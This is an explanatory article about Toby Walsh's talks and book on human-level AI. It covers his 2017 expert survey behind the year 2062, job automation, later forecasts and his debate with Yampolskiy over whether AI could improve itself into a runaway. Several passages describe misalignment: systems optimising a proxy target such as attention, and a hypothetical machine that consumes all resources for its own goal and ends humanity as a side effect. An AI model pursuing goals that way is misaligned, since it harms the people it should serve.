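# Toby Walsh's talks on "2062: The World that AI Made" and autonomous weapons

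## Who is Toby Walsh, and what do the talks on 2062 say?

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist, professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at UNSW Sydney and chief scientist of its AI institute. Outside the field, he is known mainly for campaigning against weapons that attack without a human decision and for *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018), a book about society once machines are as intelligent as people. He discussed the book at writers' festivals, on podcasts and with broadcasters. In all these talks, he argues that machines will probably match human intelligence within decades, that work and politics will change well before then, and that whether people end up better off depends on choices they make now.

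Walsh studied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. His research is mostly on AI that reasons with explicit rules. In constraint programming, a person lists the conditions a solution must meet, such as every ward having a nurse and no nurse working two shifts in a row, and a program searches for an arrangement that meets them all. Satisfiability is the similar problem in logic of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Walsh has edited handbooks on both. He also works on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as in an election.

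His first popular book, *It's Alive!* (2017), explained the technology. The later ones are:

- *2062* (2018), on what AI will do to society.
- *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), on the ethics of AI.
- *Faking It* (2023), on what is artificial about artificial intelligence.
- *The Shortest History of AI* (2025), a history of the field. Dao, in *André Dao reviews ‘The Shortest History of AI’ by Toby Walsh*, found in it an unequivocal faith that researchers will match human intelligence and that humanity will benefit.
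- *God AI* (2026), on whether machines could become so intelligent that humanity is finished. It went on sale on 1 September, according to Apple Books' *God AI* (2026) page.

A few terms recur. High-level machine intelligence, the version of human-level AI in Walsh's survey of experts, means a computer that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. A superintelligence is a machine much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract from *God AI*, illustrates a failure of alignment with the story of the king who wished that everything he touched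 would turn to gold and had his wish granted literally.

### The talks

UNSW Centre for Ideas' *The end of the world (as we know it)* is a recording of Walsh's talk at the 2018 Festival of Dangerous Ideas, chaired by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. The talk was billed as being about the end of equality, of politics, of the West and "maybe, the end of us", but most of it dealt with more immediate issues. UNSW reported that Walsh talked about personal data, election manipulation and who is responsible for a machine's actions.

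Adelaide Festival's *2062* page gives a more optimistic description of Walsh's 2019 Adelaide Writers' Week session, which was chaired by the former senator Scott Ludlam and looked at how the right settings today could lead to a bright future. At the Mountain Echoes festival in Bhutan that August, Walsh discussed jobs, biased algorithms and self-driving cars. The Bridging the Gaps podcast episode *2062* adds the more speculative topics of conscious robots and uploading the brain to the cloud. Encyclopaedia Britannica also has a podcast with Walsh on the book.

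The best source for Walsh's argument in his own words is BETA's *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?*, a podcast from the Australian government's behavioural economics team. Walsh explains that 300 colleagues in effect chose the year 2062 through a survey, then discusses lost skills, retraining and the courts. By October 2026 his talks had a new subject. The Weekly Times' *Author’s platform* (2026) announced an evening at Ryde Library in Sydney on *God AI* and whether it is game over for humanity.

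### Why machines would match us, and what changes first

Walsh starts from the idea that human intelligence is nowhere near a natural limit. Deodhar (2019), in *Toby Walsh on why machines should become smarter than us*, reported his argument in Bhutan that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that it is "terribly conceited" to suppose that nothing could be smarter. Machine intelligence need not resemble ours, either, since aeroplanes and birds fly by different methods.

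The book gives further reasons to expect machines to surpass humans. Walsh (2020), in *Book Excerpt*, points out that computer memory doesn't have to fit inside a skull, as human memory does. He gives more weight to what he calls co-learning. A teacher must turn thought into speech and a pupil must turn it back into thought, with losses at both steps, but digital devices can skip both. Jude, in *Toby Wals’ 2062*, summarises the book's example, in which Tesla can send what one of its cars learns to all the others as code. Walsh names the successor to *Homo sapiens* "*Homo digitalis*", which would live partly in our brains and partly in the digital world.

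All of the social damage could happen before this. Mal Warwick on Books quotes Walsh on the dangers in the book: "Most of them require only the stupid AI we have today". Walsh made the same point in *Artificial intelligence* (2019), from the German broadcaster DW, saying that the stupidity of machines to which we hand responsibility is what should frighten people. The German edition of the book, *2062* (Walsh, 2019), has separate chapters on the "end" of work, war, human values, equality, privacy and politics, among others.

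Some of the losses are small and already here. Walsh told BETA that his may be the last generation able to subtract, and that map reading will probably go next. This could change us physically, since London taxi drivers who memorise the city's streets develop a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. But we usually gain something from new technologies too. Most societies lost their oral tradition to writing, but got Shakespeare in return. Walsh judges a new technology by whether the trade is as good as that one, and he does not assume it always will be.

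In his Festival of Dangerous Ideas talk, Walsh discussed privacy using the example of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that took Facebook users' data for political campaigns. He said people were outraged by the theft but paid too little attention to the use of the data to manipulate voters. How many votes the firm changed is disputed. He expects the next step to be the use of bodily data from smartwatches, and the wearer often does not own that data. People can misstate their preferences online, he said, "but you can't lie about your heartbeat".

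In the same talk, Walsh gives his best-known example of misalignment. "Facebook is an example of the alignment problem," UNSW quotes him as saying, because it is "optimised for your attention" and not for political debate or a better society. Engineers give the ranking system a measurable target, such as how long people keep looking, and the system learns to show whatever increases it. If angry or divisive posts hold attention, users see more of them, although nobody set out to divide the public.

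The Facebook example is useful because it involves no superintelligence or malice, but it conflates two problems. Facebook's ranking arguably did what the company wanted, which was to sell advertising, so the conflict was largely between the company and the public. King Midas, by contrast, got a result he himself did not want. Better engineering might help Midas, but it wouldn't help much against a firm that profits from the outcome. Walsh's answer for such a firm is regulation.

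He also tends to describe the cause as literal-mindedness. Computers, he told BETA, are "frustratingly literal devices" that do exactly and only what people tell them. He therefore forecasts a "golden age of philosophy", in which companies hire chief philosophical officers because somebody has to define "fair" precisely enough for a program. His description fits a constraint solver very well but fits a language model less well, because a language model learns from examples and guesses at what a vague request means. Nobody can find its values by reading a list of instructions, which makes the problem harder than the one Walsh describes.

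Walsh would keep some decisions from machines, however capable they become. His main example is the software that American courts use to help decide who loses their liberty. A machine has no empathy and nobody can punish it, so he thinks it cannot be accountable for such a decision.

### Which jobs go, and who gains

Walsh has given different audiences different answers about employment. In the book he writes that "no one can say what the net effect on employment will be". In the July 2019 DW interview, he warned of an underclass of "unemployed and unemployable" people while a few robot owners hold the wealth. A month later in Bhutan, according to Deodhar, he said the fear of mass job losses was misplaced because new technology always brings new jobs.

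Walsh's most careful treatment of jobs is in *More than programming?*, a 2023 book chapter, and it contradicts the Bhutan version. He writes that no law of economics requires a new technology to create as many jobs as it destroys, and he uses horses as his example. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, after sixty years in which railways and the telegraph had only increased the demand for them. By 1960, after the arrival of the internal combustion engine, it had three million. An economist in 1900 who extrapolated from the past would have badly mispredicted the demand for horses.

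In this chapter, Walsh also challenges the most famous number in the debate, the 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within about two decades. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a program on those labels, and used it to classify the other 632. They had marked 37 of the 70, or 53 per cent, as at risk, so Walsh finds it unsurprising that the program put about half of all jobs at risk. A classifier doesn't have to reproduce the proportions of its training data, but the labels clearly matter, and Walsh checked them by asking 300 experts in AI and robotics and nearly 500 members of the public about the same 70 occupations. The public agreed almost exactly with the Oxford labels, while the experts counted around 20 per cent fewer jobs at risk.

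Even if the 47 per cent figure is correct, it would not mean 47 per cent unemployment. Walsh says airlines could nearly do without pilots today, but passengers want one on board. Working hours may also keep falling, as they have in the US, where they went from around 60 a week to 33. Ageing populations will have fewer people looking for work.

Walsh divides jobs into "closed" and "open" ones to distinguish those that will disappear from those that will remain. A closed job, such as washing windows or processing insurance claims, has a fixed amount of work, so a machine that does it more cheaply replaces the worker. In an open job, the amount of work grows as the work gets cheaper. Chemists with better tools do more chemistry, and detectives look into crimes they currently ignore.

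Most jobs fall in between, and in law the number that survive will depend heavily on demand. Walsh cites an estimate that machines could soon do about a quarter of a lawyer's work. Three quarters of today's lawyers could then do all of today's legal work, so demand would have to grow by a third to keep everyone employed. Walsh expects cheaper legal services to bring in new clients and more work for experienced lawyers, but he doubts that many entry-level jobs will survive.

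He applies the same reasoning to truck drivers, whose jobs some people think are safe because a self-driving truck will always meet situations it can't handle. One remote driver could step in for several trucks, so there would be fewer jobs even if the work never disappeared. (Starsky Robotics, his example of a company testing this, had closed in 2020.) He says maintaining the robots won't create enough jobs to replace those lost, because in car factories a couple of repairers replaced thousands of welders and painters.

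Walsh thinks jobs can be safe from automation for several reasons. Plumbers and electricians work in places that robots handle badly. Some people earn too little to be worth replacing, which is why he said in The Week's *Bollywood will start using digital actors, predicts AI researcher* (2019) that India would feel the effects later than richer countries, though he expected its outsourced call centres to disappear. We may also prefer to leave some jobs, such as judge or hairdresser, to humans. He advises everyone else to aim for a corner of what he calls the "triangle of opportunity": technical skill, emotional and social intelligence, or creativity and craft.

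The case for the technical corner has aged worst. The chapter says that getting computers to program themselves is still very challenging, but writing code is now among the things AI does best. Walsh's 2019 claim that long-form journalism was "very safe" hasn't lasted either. He said machines were a long way from in-depth analysis or gathering data from several sources, and chatbots now do both on request. The case for carpenters and carers looks stronger because it rests on physical work and on what customers want from other people.

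Walsh cites a 2017 study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo as evidence that automation can reduce employment overall. They estimated that each additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers in the United States between 1993 and 2007 cut the share of people in work by 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.5 per cent. This is good evidence against the claim that new jobs always make up for lost ones. But the study concerns factory robots, so we can infer little from it about how software will affect lawyers or designers.

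Who gains then depends on ownership. In *A golden age of philosophy*, a 2020 Goethe-Institut interview, Walsh named inequality and fractured politics as the two key choices facing society. A colleague of his worries less about robots rising up than about people rising up first. The hopeful alternative is that machines "take the sweat" and everyone gets more free time. Walsh points to companies that tried a four-day week and found staff happier and just as productive, so they could pay the same wages for fewer days. However, firms volunteer for such trials, and those that expect to lose from a shorter week presumably don't. According to the chapter, the hopeful outcome depends on redistribution, because the extra wealth creates work elsewhere only if taxes and other measures spread it.

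### "Technology is not destiny"

In all the talks, Walsh rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, and argues for "societal determinism" instead. He calls the first view "the wrong picture" because "society gets to push back and change the technology". His historical evidence is the Industrial Revolution, which people made bearable with unions, labour laws, universal education and the welfare state. Workers also won the weekend, half a day at a time. In Bhutan he added recent cases: Europe's data protection law, British and Australian taxes aimed at technology companies, and the Australian law that made social media owners responsible for violent footage after the Christchurch massacre.

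Jude otherwise admires the book but thinks it relies too heavily on government. He writes that international rules did not stop states from using chemical weapons on their own citizens, and he would regulate particular uses of AI, such as lending and policing, rather than the collection and processing of data. The examples from Bhutan show that governments can make rules for technology companies, but not that those rules changed what the companies build, which "societal determinism" requires.

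Walsh's position also contains a tension. He relies on politics to deal with AI, even though he argues that AI is already damaging politics and told DW that politics had "completely failed us" on climate change, leaving technical fixes as the only hope. He would probably answer that societies have reformed themselves under pressure before. But he told the Goethe-Institut that it took two world wars and the Great Depression to start many of the reforms he admires, and he has since brought his date for human-level AI forward to about 2042.

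## Where does the year 2062 come from, and does it still stand?

The year comes from the same survey that Walsh used to check the Oxford estimate of jobs at risk, which he ran between 20 January and 5 February 2017. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) describes three groups of respondents: 200 people who had published at one of two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The readers had followed a link in an article about a program that beat top poker players, and Walsh assumed that most of them were not AI experts.

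The first seven questions covered the 70 occupations from the Oxford study, ten at a time. In the last question, respondents estimated the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a computer that matches a typical human in most professions. The table shows each group's median dates and the average number of the 70 occupations that its members thought were at risk.

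| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (200) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts (101) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| Readers (548) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The readers' figure for occupations comes from only 473 people. *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, says the reason for the small number is unclear.

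The 2061 in the table means that half of the AI experts expected a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by about that year, while the other half expected that chance to come later or never. It is not a prediction that HLMI will arrive then. The experts' dates for a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance are 74 years apart.

The two expert groups gave similar answers, but the readers' date for even odds was more than two decades earlier. Walsh concluded that technical obstacles might give society more time to prepare than the public feared, and that the public's expectations might need dampening.

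### How the answers became a year

The survey's options were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never, so nobody could have answered "2062". When a median fell between two options, Walsh interpolated, presumably by treating the answers as evenly spread across the gap.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of a group chose 2050 or earlier for even odds, and 62 per cent chose 2075 or earlier. Reaching 50 per cent takes 10 of the 22 percentage points between those shares, and 10/22 of 25 years is about 11 years, so the median is 2061. If only 57 per cent had chosen 2075 or earlier, the same calculation would give 2065. In this example, the answers of about five people in a group of 100 account for the whole difference between the AI and robotics experts.

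The method also assumes that someone who expected even odds in 2055 chose 2075, though they may well have chosen 2050, which is closer. If everyone rounded to the nearest option, the 40 per cent in the example would include people with dates up to about 2062 and the 62 per cent would include people with dates up to about 2087, which would move the median to about 2074. We can be sure only that fewer than half of the experts chose 2050 or earlier and more than half chose 2075 or earlier.

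The experts' 90 per cent dates are less reliable. Both are later than 2100, the last specific year respondents could choose, so they depend on the end point Walsh assumed for "after 2100", which he does not report.

The paper gives no combined date for the two expert groups. If we average 2061 and 2065, weighted by group size, we get about 2062. This is a reconstruction, but it matches the median that Walsh gave BETA.

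DW reports instead that Walsh chose 2062 because his daughter would then be as old as he was when he wrote the book. Both explanations could be true, since medians of 2061 and 2065 left him some choice of year. We have only the survey explanation in Walsh's own words.

### What the publicity claims

Walsh was fairly careful on the podcast, saying that the answers varied greatly and that 8 per cent of the experts had said "never". He also said that the other 92 per cent had all chosen some time in the next 50 or 100 years, which was less careful because the answer "after 2100" has no upper limit.

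The people promoting his work have been less careful. UNSW Centre for Ideas advertised his 2018 festival talk by saying that experts estimate we will have created machines as intelligent as humans by 2062, and the publisher of Walsh's book attributes much the same prediction to "leading" experts. Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency, says on its page *The World that AI Made* that most experts predict we are likely to have such machines by then.

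The agency's version is wrong about both how many experts agreed and what they predicted. Because 2062 is a median, only half the experts, not a majority, gave HLMI at least a 50 per cent chance by that year, and that is a weaker prediction than "likely". The date by which most of the experts thought HLMI likely must be later than 2062.

All three descriptions also replace the survey's definition with "as intelligent as" humans. A computer could do most jobs as well as an average worker and still be worse than people at many other things. Walsh makes the same substitution when he tells BETA that the date is when machines would be "finally as smart as humans".

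### What other surveys found

Walsh took his definition of HLMI from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The 170 respondents, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. Walsh suspected that this was too early because of who the respondents were. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field that tries to build machines with broad, human-like abilities, and people who choose that field might be expected to think success is near.

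This probably explains some of the gap. The AGI group's median was 2040, while the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. But 2050 is 11 years earlier than the date from Walsh's AI experts, even though AI had advanced quickly between the two surveys. Response rates might also matter. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65 per cent of the AGI group replied, but only 29 per cent of the most-cited authors did. Walsh does not report a response rate for his experts.

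Half a year before Walsh's survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace and colleagues used the same term, HLMI, for a much harder target, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They pointed out that surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates. But their respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, the same year Walsh's AI experts gave for the easier target.

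Different people answered the two surveys, so the match could be a coincidence. I suspect not entirely.

Many respondents may have answered with a general idea of human-level AI in mind rather than the exact definition. Forecasts also varied by region, with researchers who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those who took it in North America expecting it in 74. The date a survey produces therefore depends partly on the mix of countries in its sample. Walsh reports that mix for his readers but not for his experts.

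Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two later rounds. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, followed the launch of ChatGPT. In every round, the researchers asked some respondents about all tasks and others about all occupations, with these results:

| Round | Even odds: machines better at every task | Even odds: every occupation automatable |
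|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks barely changed over six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. The date for occupations also came forward, by 48 years, but was still almost 70 years later than the date for tasks. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job.

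*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored this. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but suggest that the steps leading up to the question may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated.

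If thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious, it could have affected Walsh's survey too, since his respondents judged 70 occupations before they reached the question on HLMI. But this cannot fully explain the 2062 date, because the readers answered the same questions and still gave 2039.

The form of the question also has a large effect on the answers. In the 2023 round, some respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, as in Walsh's survey, and they put even odds 17 years away, at about 2040. Others gave the probability for a fixed year, and their answers put even odds 34 years away, at about 2057. Effects this large are a good reason not to quote a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions on tasks and occupations, and recommends saying that full automation will most likely become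 feasible between 2048 and 2103.

A more recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers only non-physical work and reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047.

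Those dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the experts' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40 per cent, and interpolating between their dates puts even odds in the late 2050s. So in spring 2026, the expert panel's forecast was still close to Walsh's date, although its target had a higher standard of performance than his and did not require physical work.

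### Walsh's new date, and the test so far

Walsh himself has moved further. In *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, an article for the British magazine Big Issue, he says of his book that recent progress means he "might update the title today to 2042". He probably wrote the article in the winter of 2025–26, because he says Yann LeCun, who announced his departure from Meta in November 2025, led AI there "until recently".

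The new date, 2042, is a personal estimate, and Walsh cites no new survey for it. He also describes the book as having predicted that AI would *exceed* human intelligence in about 40 years, which is more than his survey asked about. But 2042 is close to the 2040 that researchers gave in 2023 when asked in the same form, and only three years later than the date given by readers of The Conversation, whose expectations Walsh had thought too high.

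There are good reasons to think the experts of 2017 were too cautious, at least about intellectual work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September.

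Todd's most striking example comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who, like Walsh's AI experts, had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. If the solution holds up, the researchers' estimate was almost three decades too late.

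Some forecasters have expected progress too soon. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within about a year. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Opinion also changes quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how many experts moved their dates back during 2025, and how the mood reversed within months.

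Researchers have been too optimistic about some practical jobs. In 2016, they expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, work in shops by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for all three jobs were later, while the date for automating AI research was earlier. Progress has been much faster on work that people do at a computer.

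The main reason HLMI, as Walsh defined it, has not arrived is that his definition covers most professions, and many of those depend on hands and bodies. No robot can yet replace a typical nurse, electrician, cook or builder. The forecasts Todd examined mostly concern software, mathematics and revenue, so they are little help in predicting when one will.

AI cannot yet do everything that desk jobs involve either. According to 80,000 Hours, it can now complete software tasks that would take a professional a whole day, but it is less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. In May 2026, the best model mentioned by the Forecasting Research Institute had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks of about three hours. An employee has to keep track of months of connected work, deal with colleagues and notice their own mistakes. Todd also reports that AI has had no large effect on employment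 or economic output so far, but this is weaker evidence because companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

The "typical human" in the definition makes the target easier to reach, since a machine only has to match an average lawyer or accountant. For work of that kind, 2062 now looks much too late, and even 2042 may be too late. An early arrival of HLMI would not strictly refute the survey, because the AI experts gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2035, but it would be an outcome they thought unlikely.

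For the full definition, a lot depends on what "most professions" means. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not saying whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the ones that most working people do, and Walsh reused their wording. The two readings could give quite different dates, because many specialised office occupations might be automatable well before the smaller number of jobs, such as cleaning, caring and building, that employ a great many people.

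## Does Walsh think AI could run away or wipe out humanity?

Walsh has long expected machines to surpass human intelligence and doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. His view of whether they could wipe us out has changed. A person can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, engineers might take decades to build a superhuman machine, without an intelligence explosion, and it could still be dangerous.

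Walsh explained his doubts about an intelligence explosion in a short paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". He was arguing against the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine that beat us at every intellectual activity would design better machines than we can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones still, and they would soon leave us far behind. Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding ours by orders of magnitude.

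Walsh gives six arguments against a singularity. A year later, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had published almost the same arguments himself in 2015. He thanks Walsh for encouraging the reply. They mainly disagree about how likely a singularity is, with Walsh thinking it improbable and Yampolskiy leaning towards expecting one.

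### Speed, thresholds and limits

Believers in a singularity often point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue. Walsh replies that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried the experiment. He suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and he cites people who think almost normally with most of their brain missing.

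That seems a stretch. A simpler reply is that Walsh expects machines to match humans, so the relevant case is a human who thinks fast. A researcher who thought a hundred times faster would get through far more research, at least until they had to wait for an experiment.

Walsh also thinks it is vain to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we supposed, and people vary in intelligence, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the smartest. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. This makes the human level special, but a laptop with unlimited memory meets the same standard, and laptops have not begun to redesign themselves.

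Reaching human level could matter simply because humans currently do the AI research. Once a machine can do that job, its owner can run thousands of copies. Walsh considers a version of this argument and finds it circular, because it assumes that a machine clever enough to match its designers is also clever enough to start a runaway. He is right that being able to match its designers doesn't imply being able to start a runaway.

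Machines can pass through the human range quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The Go programs improved by practising with a learning method that people had designed, and they did not redesign the method. The example is therefore compatible with Walsh's doubts about a singularity, but it also means machines could overtake us abruptly without one.

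Walsh also argues that intelligence may have a ceiling. No machine can send signals faster than light, and complex systems may have other limits. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain sizes that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but thinks they may be too far away to matter. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. Walsh later told an audience in Bhutan that a 20-watt brain is nowhere near the best possible, which supports his critics. If the ceiling is that high, progress towards it could look much like a singularity to the people watching.

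The argument from computational complexity is that some problems stay hard however fast the computer is. Suppose each extra town on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the shortest route. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more towns, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, even on a faster computer.

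Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve such problems, because people can't solve them either and a machine could still outdo us on many solvable ones. Walsh partly concedes this. He notes that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well in practice, but says these have limits too.

### Can AI improve itself?

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve your intelligence at it. By 2016, deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but a program that recognised speech better was no better at designing learning algorithms. People had to make those improvements. Humans also find it much easier to learn a new task than to get better at learning in general.

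Yampolskiy answers that a system better than humans in every domain would also be better at AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He admits that nobody knows whether it is, and calls this objection "probably the strongest" of the six. He also points out that the best-known argument on the other side, from the philosopher David Chalmers, depends on an assumption. Chalmers reasoned that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will produce a superintelligence. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.

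Walsh's evidence from 2016 is out of date. A speech recogniser could not do research on speech recognition, but a language model can write programs, including programs for training language models. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs on the company's Gemini models. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1 per cent. In Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, an interview from August 2026, Walsh says AI helps him with proofs and that scientists who refuse to use it won't be able to compete, because others will do research much faster. He compares those who refuse to astronomers who don't use the largest telescope.

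Unlike a telescope, which makes astronomers more productive but does not build the next telescope, AI now does some of the work of building its successors. This blurs the sharp line that Walsh drew between doing a task and improving the method. But AI is still weak on long tasks, and research projects can last months and need somebody to choose the question. Some help from AI is also not enough for a runaway, because each improvement has to make the next one at least about as large.

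### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Walsh argues that most AI systems improve easily at first and then get stuck. A machine might therefore improve itself forever without getting very far, as in his example of a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last.

Suppose its intelligence starts at 100 and the first improvement adds 50. The next adds 25, then 12.5, and the total goes from 150 to 175 to 187.5. It gets ever closer to 200 but never passes it. More generally, call the first gain *g* and the ratio of each gain to the one before it *r*. The gains add up to *g* + *gr* + *gr*² and so on. Multiplying this sum by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so the sum minus *r* times the sum is *g*. For any *r* between 0 and 1, therefore:

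limit = starting level + *g* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, that is 100 + 50/0.5, or 200. If *r* is 1 or more, there is no limit. The table uses the same starting level and first gain throughout.

| *r* | After 5 improvements | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 197 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 305 | 597 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 345 | 2,075 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 350 | 2,600 | none |
| 1.1 | 405 | about 58,300 | none |

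The argument therefore depends on *r*, and Walsh's choice of one half is only an illustration. Even a process with a limit could take a machine far beyond us, as the row for 0.99 shows. We would also learn little from the early results, because after five improvements a system with a ceiling of 600 is only a quarter below one that will grow without end.

Yampolskiy points out that gains can shrink forever and still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., in which the ratio between successive terms rises towards 1. The mathematics is correct, but the sum grows extremely slowly. A machine that started at 100 and gained 50, then 25, then 16.7, following this pattern, would need about 272 million improvements to reach 1,100. Walsh could accept unlimited growth of this kind because it is nothing like an explosion. Yampolskiy's other reply, that a system's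 later discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, is more troubling for Walsh because it would push *r* above 1.

How long each improvement takes also matters. Suppose every improvement adds 50, but the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many improvements would then fit into two years. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Walsh distinguishes from the exponential growth that most believers predict. Improvements can also take longer each time. Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, described a "complexity brake", in which every advance in understanding intelligence requires more specialised knowledge than the last. If each improvement took twice as long as the one before, growth could be slow even with *r* above 1.

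Nobody can simply measure *r*, because intelligence has no agreed unit. A system that scores 100, then 200, 400 and 800 has an *r* of 2. If we count doublings instead, each gain is one doubling and *r* is 1. Walsh raises this problem at the start of his paper, then assumes that some reasonable scale exists. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent doesn't give us *r* either, because it is only one gain and a ratio needs two. Walsh has good reasons to say that a runaway isn't inevitable, but calling it "improbable" requires an estimate of *r*, which neither he nor Yampolskiy has.

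### Three reasons not to be afraid

In 2017, Fox News listed Walsh among the academics who disagreed with Elon Musk's warnings, citing his Wired article "Elon Musk is wrong. The AI singularity won't kill us all". In his Big Issue article, where he moved his date to 2042, he was still reassuring readers, giving three reasons not to fear superintelligent AI.

One argument is that intelligence will bring "wisdom and humility", since the smartest people know how little they know. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Making a chess program stronger, for example, doesn't bring it any closer to evaluating whether winning matters. A machine could also be humble about facts, and check its plans carefully for mistakes, while pursuing a goal that is terrible for us. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes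 about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a danger that involves no malice, in which humanity dies out as a side effect of a machine using all available resources for some other purpose.

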